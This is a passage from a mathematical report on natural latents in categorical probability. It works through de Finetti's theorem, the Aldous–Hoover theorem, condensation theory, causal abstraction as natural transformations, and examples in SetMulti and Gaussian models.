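Let E be the entries in even positions and O the entries in odd positions. Given Q, all the entries are independent, so Q mediates between E and O. We still need to show that E and O each determine Q. The following derivation, worked out for this report, uses only the three assumptions above.

Take any model that draws Q from μ and then samples the sequence from Q, and write R for (X2, X3, …).

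1. Reordering the sequence leaves its joint state with Q unchanged, so a conditional of Q given the sequence ignores reordering. By step 3 of the previous proof, applied to the deterministic counterpart of this conditional, it also ignores X1. Hence X1 ⊥ Q | R.
2. With both Q and R present, we can now produce X1 in two ways, by sampling from Q or by running c on R. Both give the correct joint state, so the two processes are almost surely equal.
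3. By compatibility, the distributions they sample from are almost surely equal too, so Q = c♯(R).
4. Given Q, every position is a sample from Q. So E and O each have the same joint state with Q as R does, apart from the numbering, and Q = c♯(E) = c♯(O).

Q is therefore an exact natural latent over E and O. The earlier theorems apply because conditionals imply the hidden step. Any mediator Bob uses between the two halves determines Q, whether it describes the metal in the coin or the habits of the person tossing it.

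The derivation also shows that μ is unique under the three assumptions. Step 3 applies to every possible μ and shows that μ must be the distribution of c♯(R), which p determines. Fritz and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they had not been able to prove uniqueness from these assumptions.

The earlier objection that Alice and Bob must divide the world into the same two observables doesn't apply to an exchangeable sequence. Step 4 works for any infinite set of positions, so every division into two infinite parts has the same natural latent. Alice can compare even positions with odd ones while Bob compares prime-numbered positions with the rest, though they must still agree on what counts as one entry.

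### Frequencies and the law of large numbers

The proof shows that each half determines Q, but it doesn't give a practical way to calculate Q. In ordinary probability, the law of large numbers provides one, since the proportion of entries in an event S converges almost surely to Q(S).

Finite batches approach the exact case as they grow. If two batches have n flips each and the bias has a uniform prior, the mean squared difference between their frequencies is 1/(3n). The typical difference is about 0.018 for n = 1000 and 0.0006 for n = 1,000,000. The mean squared difference is positive for every finite n, so the bias is only an approximate natural latent for finite batches.

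A categorical law of large numbers has to express the limit without a notion of distance. Fritz, Gonda and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Measures and Strong Laws of Large Numbers in Categorical Probability*, do so with an *empirical sampling morphism* es : X^ℕ → X, which takes an infinite sequence and returns a random value with the sequence's limiting frequencies. It has to satisfy two axioms:

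- Reordering finitely many entries of the input makes no difference.
- If a sequence is exchangeable, replacing it with repeated samples from es leaves its joint state with all other variables unchanged.

Some sequences have no limiting frequencies, so es is only partially defined. For example, let entry i be 0 if ⌈log₂ i⌉ is even and 1 if it is odd. The runs of equal entries keep doubling in length, so the frequencies oscillate forever. The process es is also undefined on the sequence 1, 2, 3, …, because each number has limiting frequency 0 and the frequencies don't add up to 1. Fritz and colleagues therefore work in *quasi-Markov categories*, where a process may be undefined on some inputs.

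For our purposes, their most useful result is

es♯ ∘ samp^(ℕ) = id.

If we draw an infinite sample from a distribution and compute the sample's frequencies, we recover the distribution. They also assume positivity, and under that assumption this equation makes Q a function of E and of O. They also show that the limiting frequencies are a sufficient statistic for an exchangeable sequence, and they recover the usual strong law of large numbers for variables with a finite mean.

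This route needs positivity, countable products, an empirical sampling morphism for every object, and two technical conditions, but it does not assume conditionals. As Fritz and colleagues acknowledge, the second axiom already assumes the independence that de Finetti's theorem is supposed to establish. Neither result replaces the other, because the 2021 theorem derives the independence and the empirical axioms describe how to read off the latent.

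Empirical sampling morphisms are not unique. The paper constructs one for real numbers that assigns all the probability to 0 for the sequence −1, −1/2, −1/3, …, but is undefined for 1, 1/2, 1/3, …. Reversing the sign convention gives a different morphism. Alice and Bob could each choose one and still agree almost surely on any exchangeable sequence, because both recover the same Q.

### Drawing from an urn

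A finite exchangeable sequence need not be a mixture of independent, identically distributed sequences. If an urn holds one red and one blue ball and both are drawn in turn, the two orders are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable, but their colours never match. In such a mixture, with θ the random probability of red, the probability of a match would be the average of θ² + (1 − θ)², which is at least ½.

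The two draws do have a natural latent, since either colour determines the other. More generally, suppose we empty an urn with r red balls and split the draws into two halves. If the first half contains N1 red balls, the second contains r − N1, so each half determines N1. Given N1, all arrangements within each half are equally likely and the halves are independent. N1 is therefore an exact natural latent, but it describes how the red balls are divided between these two halves, and another split would give a different latent.

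Even this latent is lost if we stop drawing early. If we draw two balls without replacement from an urn with two red and two blue, all four colour pairs are possible, so only a constant latent is redundant. But the colours match with probability 1/3, so the draws are correlated and a constant does not mediate between them.

The theorem does hold approximately for a short part of a long sequence. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman gave bounds in 1980, and one of them has a simple proof. Write the values of n exchangeable variables on n balls and put them in an urn. The first k variables are then k draws without replacement. If we replace each ball after drawing it, we get a mixture of independent draws. The two procedures differ only if we draw the same ball twice, which has probability at most

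k(k − 1)/(2n).

The probability of any event about the first k variables changes by at most this amount. For k = 10 and n = 1000, the bound is 0.045. Diaconis and Freedman also proved a bound of ck/n for variables with c possible values, which is 0.02 for coin flips with the same k and n.

A latent needs both mediation, which is nearly exact when k is small compared with n, and redundancy, which improves as k grows. The bias is therefore a good approximate latent over two long batches that are a small part of a much longer exchangeable sequence. When the batches make up the whole sequence, the bound is uninformative.

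### Where the theorem holds

In 2021, Fritz and colleagues knew of no category besides BorelStoch that satisfied all three assumptions. FinStoch and Gauss have no object for infinite sequences.

SetMulti has infinite products of sets, but they are not countable powers in the required sense, because the set of binary sequences with exactly one 1 and the set with at most one 1 allow the same values at every finite set of positions. A check for this report shows that de Finetti's theorem fails in SetMulti. Reordering preserves the set with exactly one 1, but this set is not a mixture of independent, identical choices. Such a mixture would allow all sequences over {0}, {1} or {0, 1}, or a union of these sets of sequences, so it would include a constant sequence, and the set with exactly one 1 contains none.

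A newer version of the theorem covers more spaces. Chen, Fritz and colleagues (2025), in *The Aldous-Hoover Theorem in Categorical Probability*, replace distribution objects with the *Cauchy–Schwarz axiom*. Suppose we run two processes on copies of the same random input, and the joint output has the same distribution whether we use f twice, g twice, or one of each. The axiom says that f and g are then almost surely equal. In measure-theoretic probability it holds because, for every event D,

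∫ f(D|x)² p(dx) = ∫ f(D|x) g(D|x) p(dx) = ∫ g(D|x)² p(dx)

implies that the integral of (f(D|x) − g(D|x))² is 0. Chen and colleagues show that the new assumptions hold for two wider classes of measurable spaces, the analytic and the universally measurable ones.

This version of the theorem gives a natural latent by a different route, worked out here. Suppose we split the sequence into three infinite parts. By the theorem, the entries of any two parts are independent given the third, so each part mediates between the other two. These are the three conditions for the third part, which consists of ordinary observations, to be a stochastic natural latent over the other two. The earlier conversion from stochastic to deterministic latents works in Stoch, so replacing the third part with the posterior given that part yields an exact natural latent over the other two.

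Some restriction on spaces is necessary. In 1979 Lester Dubins and Freedman constructed an exchangeable sequence that is not a mixture of independent ones. The following example has the same purpose. Choose θ uniformly from [0, 1], then draw infinitely many points uniformly from the vertical line at θ in the unit square. We now shrink the square to a badly behaved subset S:

1. Consider every closed set of sequences that has positive probability. Each contains sequences from as many lines as there are real numbers.
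2. Go through these sets in a transfinite list, with fewer than continuum many before each one. From each set, pick a sequence on a line not used before, and put its points in S.
3. S then has only countably many points on each line. But the sequences in S don't fit inside any Borel set of probability less than 1, so the original probabilities define an exchangeable distribution on sequences in S.

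This cannot be a mixture of independent sequences, because almost every component would have to spread its probability evenly along one line while putting all of it on countably many points, which is impossible. Any single point determines θ, so θ is redundant. It is not a mediator in Stoch, since no process can generate the points of S from θ. There is no other natural latent either, because it would be a function of O from which we could generate E, and O determines the line, so the same contradiction arises. Under the textbook definition of conditional independence, θ does mediate, as in the earlier example where two observables recorded the same point.

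| Markov category | Conditionals | Countable powers | De Finetti's theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| BorelStoch | yes | yes | holds |
| Analytic or universally measurable spaces | yes | yes | holds |
| FinStoch, Gauss | yes | no | has no infinite sequences to apply to |
| SetMulti | yes | no | fails for sets of sequences |
| Stoch | no | not always | fails |

### Most scenes are not exchangeable

Exchangeability is a strong condition on the agents' predictions. Patches of a photograph don't satisfy it, because sky is more likely at the top than at the bottom. Successive frames of a film don't either.

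A sequence's distribution can stay the same under shifts in time without the sequence being exchangeable. Suppose the first bit is fair and each later bit repeats the previous one with probability 0.9. Then 0, 0, 1 has probability 0.045 and 0, 1, 0 has probability 0.005, so order matters. The long-run frequency of 1s is almost surely ½ in both the even and odd positions, so it is constant and can't account for the strong correlation between neighbouring bits.

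These two halves have no natural latent. Whatever the odd bits are, changing finitely many even bits gives another possible sequence. A variable that both halves determine therefore stays the same when finitely many even bits change, and for this chain every such variable is constant.

Models of such sequences usually have a latent for each time step. *Hidden Markov Models and the Bayes Filter in Categorical Probability* (Fritz, Klingler and colleagues, 2024) develops the standard example, the hidden Markov model, in any Markov category with conditionals. A hidden state changes step by step, and each observation depends only on the current state. The current state mediates between past and future observations, but it usually can't be determined exactly from either the past or the future observations alone. Alice then has no general guarantee that Bob's model contains her hidden states.

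### Arrays with several layers of latents

Relational data often have a different symmetry. Chen and colleagues describe a chess tournament between infinitely many Americans and infinitely many Europeans, in which every American plays every European once. The results form an infinite table Xij. If we know nothing about the players except their team, we can reorder the rows or the columns without changing our predictions. Such a table is called *row-column exchangeable*.

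The Aldous–Hoover theorem says that we can generate the array from four kinds of independent random numbers, each uniform on [0, 1]:

Xij = k(α, ξi, ηj, ζij).

The number α affects the whole tournament, as the weather might. ξi and ηj are like ratings for one American and one European player, and ζij is the luck in a single game. The categorical proof assumes conditionals, countable products and the Cauchy–Schwarz axiom, and uses distant parts of the array as latents. For a finite block of games, the rest of a player's row or column replaces that player's rating, and the games between all the other players replace α. Chen and colleagues could not prove the theorem with compatible distribution objects in place of the Cauchy–Schwarz axiom.

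These four layers are not natural latents in general. For example, let ξi and ηj be fair bits and let Xij be their sum modulo 2. Flipping every ξi and every ηj leaves the array unchanged, so the array does not determine the bits. A single row looks like a series of fair coin flips and gives no information about its bit ξi. Two rows agree in every column if their bits are equal and in no column otherwise, so comparing them shows whether their bits are equal.

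Different natural latents appear when we divide the array in different ways. In BorelStoch, de Finetti's theorem applies to a sequence of whole columns or whole rows, with an infinite list as each entry. For blocks with no shared players, we can take three infinite blocks and repeat the argument with three parts of a sequence. These derivations, done here, give exact natural latents for each division:

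| Division of the array | Natural latent | When Xij = ξi + ηj mod 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Even columns and odd columns | the distribution of a whole column | which rows have equal bits |
| Even rows and odd rows | the distribution of a whole row | which columns have equal bits |
| Two infinite blocks with no shared rows or columns | what a third such block reveals about either one | a constant |

So if Alice and Bob both model the tournament, the theorems guarantee a translation for comparisons between players but not for each player's rating. Actual chess ratings behave similarly. The predicted result depends on the difference between two ratings, so adding 100 points to everyone's rating doesn't change any predictions.

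This theorem doesn't cover many relational data sets. In a table of who is friends with whom, the rows and columns list the same people, so we can only reorder both in the same way. A related theorem covers such *jointly exchangeable* arrays in ordinary probability, but Chen and colleagues leave its categorical version to future work.

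## Comparing whole models: condensation and causal abstraction

The chess tournament has several layers of latents, but the theorems about natural latents apply to one division of the data at a time. *Condensation*, a theory Sam Eisenstat published in 2025, compares all the latents of two models at once and tracks which observables each latent helps to produce.

### One latent for every set of observables

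A model in this theory has observables X1, …, Xn and one latent Λ_S for every non-empty set S of them. A model with three observables has seven latents: Λ_123, Λ_12, Λ_13, Λ_23, Λ_1, Λ_2 and Λ_3. Many of these are usually constant. A latent is *above* an observable if its set contains that observable, so Λ_12 is above X1 and X2. The basic requirement, called *recovery*, is that each observable is a function of the latents above it.

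*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory with the example of an information desk. Clerks keep their answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a guest asks several questions at once, a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them, and the aim is to fetch as little text as possible. Material that two answers share belongs in one notebook with both tags, because otherwise the clerk fetches it twice. A notebook with too many tags is also wasteful, since clerks fetch it when nobody needs it. In *Condensation and Relevance*, Demski calls the resulting property "local relevance", meaning that a typical question needs only a small part of the stored information.

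The probabilistic version of this cost is the *conditioned score*. For a set Q of observables,

score(Q) = Σ_S H(Λ_S | all Λ_B where B strictly contains S),

where the sum runs over the sets S that share a member with Q. The entropies are conditional because anyone who fetches Λ_S also fetches the latents for all larger sets, so Λ_S only has to supply what those leave out. The fetched latents determine the observables in Q, written X_Q, so the score is never below H(X_Q). A *perfect condensation* reaches this bound for every Q.

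*Condensation: Motivation and Definitions* (Harwood, 2026) compares this with ordinary compression, where joint entropy is a lower bound on the average length of an encoding. Compression can mix everything into one block because it only has to do well on all the data together, while condensation also has to do well on every smaller query.

Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary Condensation*, gives an example with three tokens. A fair coin T picks a topic, animals or tools, and each token is then one of two words on that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". To add another layer, let a second fair coin C decide whether the first two tokens are in capitals. If the bit Wi is the choice of word for token i, the observables are

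X1 = (T, C, W1), X2 = (T, C, W2), X3 = (T, W3).

The natural arrangement is Λ_123 = T, Λ_12 = C and Λ_i = Wi, with the other latents constant. The table compares its score, in bits, with two alternatives:

| Query | Entropy | T above all three, C above X1 and X2 | T and C above all three | Each whole token stored separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 or X2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| X3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
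| X1 and X2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| X3 and one other | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| all three | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 |

Only the natural arrangement is perfect. Putting C above all three observables adds a useless bit to queries about X3, and storing whole tokens repeats the topic and the capitals.

### When a condensation is perfect

Eisenstat's Theorem 5.10 replaces the score with conditions on the variables. A model with recovery is a perfect condensation exactly when it also satisfies:

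- **Redundancy.** Each latent Λ_S is a function of every single observable in S.
- **The containment graph.** The latents satisfy the graph with an arrow from Λ_B to Λ_S whenever B strictly contains S.

Both conditions come from the cases of equality in

H(X_Q) ≤ H(all latents that Q fetches) ≤ score(Q).

The left-hand inequality is an equality when the observables in Q determine all the latents fetched. Applying this condition to one observable at a time gives redundancy. For the right-hand inequality, we expand the joint entropy one latent at a time, starting with the latents for the largest sets. Equality means that each latent depends on the earlier ones only through the latents for strictly larger sets, as in the containment graph.

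Some distributions have no perfect condensation, and Demski notes that some cannot even come close. He traces this to *interaction information*, which can be negative. For three observables, it is

H(X1) + H(X2) + H(X3) − H(X1, X2) − H(X1, X3) − H(X2, X3) + H(X1, X2, X3).

If every score were perfect, all the terms would cancel except H(Λ_123). In the token example the sum is 3 + 3 + 2 − 4 − 4 − 4 + 5 = 1, the entropy of the topic. But if X1 and X2 are independent fair bits and X3 is their sum modulo 2, the formula gives 3 − 6 + 2 = −1 bit, which cannot be the entropy of a latent.

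When a perfect condensation exists, Eisenstat's Theorem 5.15 gives a uniqueness result for its *upward cones*. The cone above a set S, written Λ_⊇S, consists of Λ_S and the latents for all larger sets containing S. If Alice and Bob have perfect condensations of the same observables, then for every S, Alice's cone above S and Bob's are functions of each other.

The individual latents need not match. Suppose Alice uses the natural arrangement, while Bob replaces C with Γ_12 = C + T mod 2 and keeps everything else. His model is also perfect, since X1 and X2 each determine Γ_12. But Γ_12 is independent of C, so neither determines the other. The cone above X1 and X2 is (T, C) in Alice's model and (T, C + T) in Bob's, and these two cones determine each other.

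### The proof without the score

Recovery and redundancy are conditions about determinism, and the containment graph describes how to build a state from boxes. We can therefore use these three conditions to define a perfect condensation in any Markov category. We derived the proof below for this report, and it assumes only some of the conditions for each agent.

**Theorem.** Suppose the hidden step holds. Let Alice's latents Λ satisfy redundancy, and let Bob's latents Γ satisfy recovery and the containment graph. Then Λ_⊇S is a function of Γ_⊇S for every S.

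1. **Join the models.** Each of Alice's latents is a function of an observable, so Bob can add it to his model by computing it from a copy of that observable. By the hidden step, this gives the only possible joint state of the two models.
2. **Translate through one observable.** Take any Xi in S. It determines every latent in Λ_⊇S, and it is itself a function of Bob's latents above it. The hidden step lets us compose these functions, so Bob's latents above Xi determine Λ_⊇S.
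3. **Find a mediator.** Take two groups of Bob's latents, where each group contains, along with any latent, the latents for all larger sets. The latents common to both groups then mediate between the groups. To see this, produce the common latents first. Each remaining box in one group takes its inputs from that group alone, so we can finish the groups separately.
4. **Intersect.** If both groups determine Λ_⊇S, the theorem that a mediator determines every redundant latent shows that their common part does too.
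5. **Repeat.** Start with Bob's latents above one observable in S, and intersect with his latents above each of the others in turn. What remains is Γ_⊇S.

For Alice's cone (T, C) and S = {1, 2}, the groups are Bob's latents above X1 and his latents above X2. Both groups contain Γ_123 and Γ_12, whose sum modulo 2 gives C.

If both condensations are perfect, running the proof in each direction gives Eisenstat's result. The one-sided theorem covers more cases, because Bob's latents may contain information that individual observables do not reveal. For example, he could put all the observables into Γ_123 and leave every other latent constant.

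Conversely, **if Alice's cones are functions of Bob's for every model of Bob's with recovery and the containment graph, then her latents satisfy redundancy.** To prove this, we choose any Xi in S and let Bob's latent for the full set of observables be Xi, and his latent for the set without Xi be all the other observables. His cone above S is then Xi, so Xi determines Λ_⊇S. Bob can build this model only if the other observables have a conditional given Xi. The earlier Stoch example, in which X2 has an extra event, shows that the converse can fail without such a conditional.

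| Part of the argument | Assumption |
|---|---|
| A perfect score is equivalent to the three conditions | finite entropies |
| Joining the models and composing translations (steps 1 and 2) | hidden step, which causality guarantees |
| Finding a mediator (step 3) | none |
| Intersecting (steps 4 and 5) | hidden step |
| Converse | conditionals |

The agreement theorem therefore holds in Stoch and SetMulti as well as in finite probability. It also covers cases where the score is useless. One example is three infinite batches of flips from a single coin whose bias is uniformly distributed. Each batch has infinite entropy, so every model has an infinite score on every query and meets the bound trivially. The three conditions still identify a perfect condensation, with the bias above all three batches and each batch as its own latent.

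With negative probabilities, agreement fails. Let every observable be constant, and let Alice's and Bob's top latents be bits A and B with this joint state:

| | B = 0 | B = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 3/2 | −1/2 | 1 |
| A = 1 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each bit is the constant 0 in its own model, so both models are perfect condensations. But A is not a function of B, because the weights for the values of A when B = 1 are non-zero but sum to 0. In quasi-Borel spaces, the counterexample with private names refutes the one-sided theorem, with the name N as Bob's top latent and the copy of X1 as Alice's. These arguments do not show whether two perfect condensations can disagree there, or whether positivity alone would be enough for agreement.

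The axioms also have no counterpart to the score, because they include no measure of information. Outside finite entropy, we therefore have no theorem that a perfect condensation minimises anything. This matters because the score is the reason to expect agents to satisfy the conditions. Separately, Demski criticises the score for ignoring how much computation is needed, and he finds it artificial that clerks must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The restated theorem doesn't depend on this account of retrieval, but without that account we need another reason to think that Alice and Bob would organise their models this way.

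### Natural latents as a special case

A natural latent over any number of observables gives a perfect condensation. We put the natural latent above all the observables, use each observable as its own lowest latent, and make all other latents constant. If Alice and Bob each do this, their natural latents are functions of each other by the agreement theorem for the full set of observables, because no set is larger than the full one. The uniqueness of natural latents is therefore a special case of agreement between condensations.

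For the other direction, we choose a group of observables in a perfect condensation and collect every latent above at least two of them. Given this collection, the chosen observables are independent, since each remaining latent is above at most one of them. We can also recover the collection from the group after removing any one observable, because each latent in the collection is above at least one of the observables left. The collection is therefore a *weak natural latent*. It is a natural latent in the usual sense if the cone above the whole group determines everything in the collection.

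For the three tokens, the collection is (T, C). Any two tokens determine it, but X3 alone does not determine C. There is no natural latent over all three, because X3 shares only T with the others, and X1 and X2 are still correlated through the capitals given T. Condensation can therefore describe some models that a single natural latent cannot.

Removing one observable from a pair leaves a single observable, so a weak natural latent over a pair is also a natural latent. Every pair in a perfect condensation must therefore have a natural latent, but this is not sufficient for a perfect condensation to exist. In the example where X3 is the sum of X1 and X2, each pair is independent and has a constant as its natural latent. In a perfect condensation, redundancy would then make every latent above two observables constant, so all three observables would be independent, but X3 is determined by X1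 and X2.

Like Wentworth and Lorell, Eisenstat assumes that the agents agree on how to divide the data. Demski suggests reading the observables as questions that already interest the agents, since any division into variables imposes a conceptual scheme. On this reading, the theorem compares how two agents explain the same questions but does not show that they will ask the same ones.

### Beyond perfect condensations

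Perfect condensation is a very strict condition. A position on the edge of a cluster may leave the cluster's centre uncertain, in which case the centre fails redundancy. Eisenstat describes an approximate uniqueness theorem for such models in *Concepts, information, and objectivity* (2026), but it is not yet clear which models the theorem usefully covers.

One known family of examples uses biased dice. Each die's bias is a latent, and each observable is the sum of rolls from a few of the dice. One can estimate a die's bias from a large enough share of the sums that involve it. The example is rather artificial, and finding more natural ones is an open problem.

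The theorem can be hard to apply to visual scenes. A latent for the rough shape of a tree is above many points of an image, and a latent for one branch is above fewer. The theorem separates the two latents only if we can estimate the tree's shape without the branch's points, but we may need those points. We can leave them out when trees are much larger than branches, but many scenes have structure at every scale in between.

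A random walk presents a similar problem. Given its position at one time, the earlier and later positions are independent, so we can use that position as the top latent, then cut each half at another time, and continue. The result satisfies the containment graph exactly. Suppose Alice makes her first cut at step 50 of 100 and Bob makes his at step 47. The walk's position at either step doesn't determine its position at the other. Each of Alice's latents can be estimated from a few of Bob's, but the match need not be one-to-one. It remains open how far this few-to-one relation extends to other models, such as magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism.

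The experimental evidence is also thin. Kirchner used the score to compare features extracted from small language models, assigning each feature to the tokens it correlated with. In artificial data with seven planted latents, a sparse autoencoder, which learns features that are mostly inactive, got 86% of the way to the score of the planted latents. When the shared latent was a choice among 50 words, principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, did better than the autoencoder. The autoencoder had used each of its four yes-or-no features for a single word. Kirchner did not test whether two sets of features with good scores agree, but suggests doing so by training two autoencoders from different random starting points.

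### Causal models as functors

Condensation compares two models of the same joint distribution. But a causal model also predicts what would happen if someone changed one of its variables. Two models can make the same predictions about every observation but different predictions about such *interventions*.

To include interventions, we start with a graph of causes. Suppose the weather V affects whether someone turns on the heaters H in a room, and both V and H affect a thermometer reading R. The *free Markov category* on this graph has a box for each node, with the node's parents as inputs. Its objects are lists of nodes, and its morphisms are the string diagrams we can draw with these boxes and the operations of copying, discarding and swapping. Two diagrams are equal only when this follows from the equations of a Markov category.

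A *functor* is a map from one category to another that preserves composition. Here it must also preserve side-by-side composition, copying and discarding. A functor F from the free category to FinStoch gives each node a finite set of values and each box a table of conditional probabilities. These determine the value of every diagram, so F is a causal model on the graph. This is the precise sense in which a Bayesian network is "just" a structure-preserving map, as remarked earlier.

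Some of these diagrams represent interventions. If we set the heaters ourselves, we leave out the box that normally controls them and treat H as an input. The diagram then gives

P(R | do(H = h)) = Σ_v P(v) P(R | v, h),

where "do" marks an intervention. If we only observe that H = h, we must use P(v|h) in place of P(v), because the heaters tell us something about the weather. The same functor answers both questions.

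### The commuting square

A detailed causal model and a simpler one can describe the same system. Englberger and Dhami (2025) define a causal abstraction as a *natural transformation* between two such functors. Both functors must start from the same free category, so we first group the detailed variables to fit the simpler graph. If F is the detailed model and G the simple one, the natural transformation supplies a map α_X from the detailed values of each variable X to its simple values. For every box f : X → Y, it must satisfy

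α_Y ∘ F(f) = G(f) ∘ α_X.

We can run the detailed process and then simplify its result, or simplify the input and then run the simple process. These are the two routes around a square, and the square *commutes* if they always give the same probabilities.

Leave out the weather, and suppose the room has a left and a right heater. The simple model records only how many are on, and whether the reading is cold. The following numbers are made up:

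| Heaters on | Cold | Warm | Hot | Not cold | Number on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0 |
| left | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| right | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 |
| both | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2 |

The simple model gives "not cold" probability 0.1, 0.4 or 0.7 when zero, one or two heaters are on. When only the right heater is on, the detailed route gives 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. The simple route replaces "right" with 1, the number of heaters on, and also gives 0.4. The left and right heaters split this probability differently between warm and hot, but the simple model doesn't represent that difference.

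If the right heater's probabilities change to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, it gives "not cold" with probability 0.5. The square then can't commute, because the simple model has only one probability for "one heater on", and the detailed routes require both 0.4 and 0.5. If people use the two heaters equally often, observations still give a well-defined average of 0.45. But intervening to turn on one heater gives "not cold" with probability 0.4 or 0.5, depending on the heater.

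The square must commute for every input, including inputs that never occur in practice, because an intervention could produce them. Almost sure equality is therefore too weak. We only need to check the square for each mechanism's box, because commuting squares combine into larger commuting squares. These checks cover every diagram, and so every intervention on the variables in the simple graph.

If α acts on each variable separately, the square for copying commutes only when α is deterministic, so the abstraction cannot add random noise to a variable.

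### Agreement on cones, disagreement on interventions

Natural latents depend only on a joint distribution, whereas a causal abstraction has to preserve whole mechanisms. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't guarantee that different agents will find the same one. Mapping every variable to a constant always satisfies the definition, and so does leaving everything unchanged. Useful abstractions can also be unrelated. Suppose a system carries two independent bits forward unchanged. If Alice keeps one bit and Bob keeps the other, both squares commute, but neither simple model determines the other.

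The agreement theorem for condensation has the form of a natural transformation between cones. Each set S is assigned the cone Λ_⊇S, and each larger set B is assigned the map that discards the latents in S's cone that are not in B's. Alice's and Bob's translations commute with these maps because both routes compute the same latents of Bob's from the same cone of Alice's. This gives a natural isomorphism up to almost sure equality, worked out here for Markov categories with causality.

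It does not extend to their causal models. In the token example, we can treat the containment graph and the functions that recover the tokens as mechanisms. If we set Alice's pair latent C to 0, the first two tokens are never in capitals. If we set Bob's pair latent C + T to 0, they are in capitals exactly when T = 1. No setting of C alone has that effect. Alice and Bob agree about every observation and can translate every cone, but they disagree about the effect of changing a single latent.

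## Latents without measure theory

The proofs about natural latents use the equations of a Markov category and the hidden step, which lets us recompute a function of an observable while other variables are present. They don't require Alice and Bob's uncertainty to take the form of a probability measure. The agents might know only which outcomes are possible (SetMulti), or they might allow only normal distributions (Gauss). Both categories have conditionals, so the theorems apply in full. Quantum systems and individual strings of data don't form Markov categories in the same way, so for these we first have to check whether the theorems can be stated.

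### Possible and impossible

In SetMulti, the agents' shared predictions are a *relation*, the set of pairs (x1, x2) that can occur. Suppose a shop sells jackets in three sizes and three colours, but stocks only these combinations:

| | Colour 1 | Colour 2 | Colour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Size 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Size 3 | no | no | yes |

The relation is {(1,1), (1,2), (2,1), (2,2), (3,3)}. Our earlier definitions now describe shapes in the table:

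- **A mediator is a cover by rectangles.** Each value of the latent allows some sizes and some colours, and every combination of them must be in stock. The rectangles may overlap, but together they must contain every "yes" and no "no".
- **A redundant latent is a label that is constant on connected components.** As in finite probability, entries in the same row or column must have the same label.
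- **A natural latent exists exactly when every component is a full rectangle.** This is the block test from finite probability, with a full rectangle in place of independence within each block.

The jackets have two components, a two-by-two block and a single entry, and both are full rectangles. Whether the jacket is size 3 is therefore a natural latent. If Bob uses the exact size as his mediator, Alice's latent is a function of it.

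Now suppose the shop stops selling (2,2). The other three entries of the block are still connected through (1,1), so whether the jacket is size 3 remains the most informative redundant latent. It no longer mediates, because among the smaller jackets colour 2 now rules out size 2. The agents can cover the remaining L-shape in several ways:

| Latent | Rectangles for the L-shape |
|---|---|
| The size | {1} × {1, 2} and {2} × {1} |
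| The colour | {1, 2} × {1} and {1} × {2} |
| Two overlapping groups | {1} × {1, 2} and {1, 2} × {1} |

If Alice uses the size and Bob uses the colour, she can't tell from "colour 1" which size he means. With the overlapping groups, (1,1) belongs to both rectangles, so the latent isn't even a function of the two observables together. Adding a combination can cause the same problem. If the shop adds (2,3) to its original stock, the two components merge into one with holes.

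These results also give a quick test for finite probability. Replacing each distribution by the set of outcomes with positive probability preserves composition, copying and discarding, so every equation in FinStoch becomes an equation in SetMulti. A natural latent in FinStoch therefore remains natural in SetMulti, so a hole in any component rules out a natural latent, whatever the non-zero probabilities are. The absence of holes doesn't guarantee a natural latent, since the correlations inside a block may still be wrong, as they are for the noisy bit.

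The conversion from stochastic to deterministic natural latents also works in SetMulti. The distribution object PX is the set of non-empty subsets of X, and the sampling map can return any element of the chosen subset. Two processes are almost surely equal when they allow the same outputs for every possible input. The corresponding maps into PX then return the same subsets for those inputs, which is the compatibility the conversion needs.

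### Normal distributions

In Gauss, the joint state of X1 and X2 is a multivariate normal distribution. Harold Hotelling introduced *canonical correlation analysis* in 1936, as Karakasis and Saad recount. It finds a weighted sum of the variables in X1 and a weighted sum of those in X2 whose correlation is as high as possible. It also determines whether a natural latent exists, which requires every canonical correlation to be 0 or 1. The derivation is this report's own and has three steps.

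1. **Choose coordinates.** Drop any constant directions, then change coordinates linearly within X1 and within X2. We can arrange for X1 to have coordinates a1, a2, … and X2 to have coordinates b1, b2, …, all with mean 0 and variance 1. The only correlations left are between matching coordinates ai and bi. These are the canonical correlations ρi, which lie between 0 and 1. Uncorrelated coordinates are independent because the distribution is normal.
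2. **Find the redundant latents.** Each coordinate of a redundant latent is a linear function of X1 and also of X2. Apart from constants, this gives Σ ui ai = Σ vi bi almost surely, so the difference has variance 0:
 Σ (ui² − 2ρi ui vi + vi²) = 0.
 No term is negative, and a term with ρi < 1 is 0 only if ui = vi = 0. (A coordinate without a partner contributes just its squared coefficient.) A redundant latent can therefore use only the pairs with ρi = 1.
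3. **Check mediation.** Those pairs are independent of all the others. Conditioning on them leaves every other correlation unchanged, so the latent mediates only if the remaining ρi are all 0.

Conversely, if every ρi is 0 or 1, the coordinates with ρi = 1 form a natural latent. The same condition applies in BorelStoch, where latents can be nonlinear, because the coordinates with ρi < 1 have a joint density that is positive everywhere. A function of one side can therefore almost surely equal a function of the other only if both are constant.

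For a two-dimensional example, let T, U and W be independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

X1 = (T + U, T − U), X2 = (T + 2W, W).

T equals half the sum of X1's entries, and it also equals the first entry of X2 minus twice the second. The canonical correlations between X1 and X2 are 1 and 0, and T is a natural latent, even though no entry of X1 has a correlation above 0.32 with any entry of X2.

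Engineers use the same idea to recover weak signals. Karakasis and Saad describe two base stations that both receive a weak signal from a phone near the boundary between their cells. Each station also receives much stronger signals from phones close to it. Canonical correlation analysis can pick out the shared signal no matter how strong the interference is.

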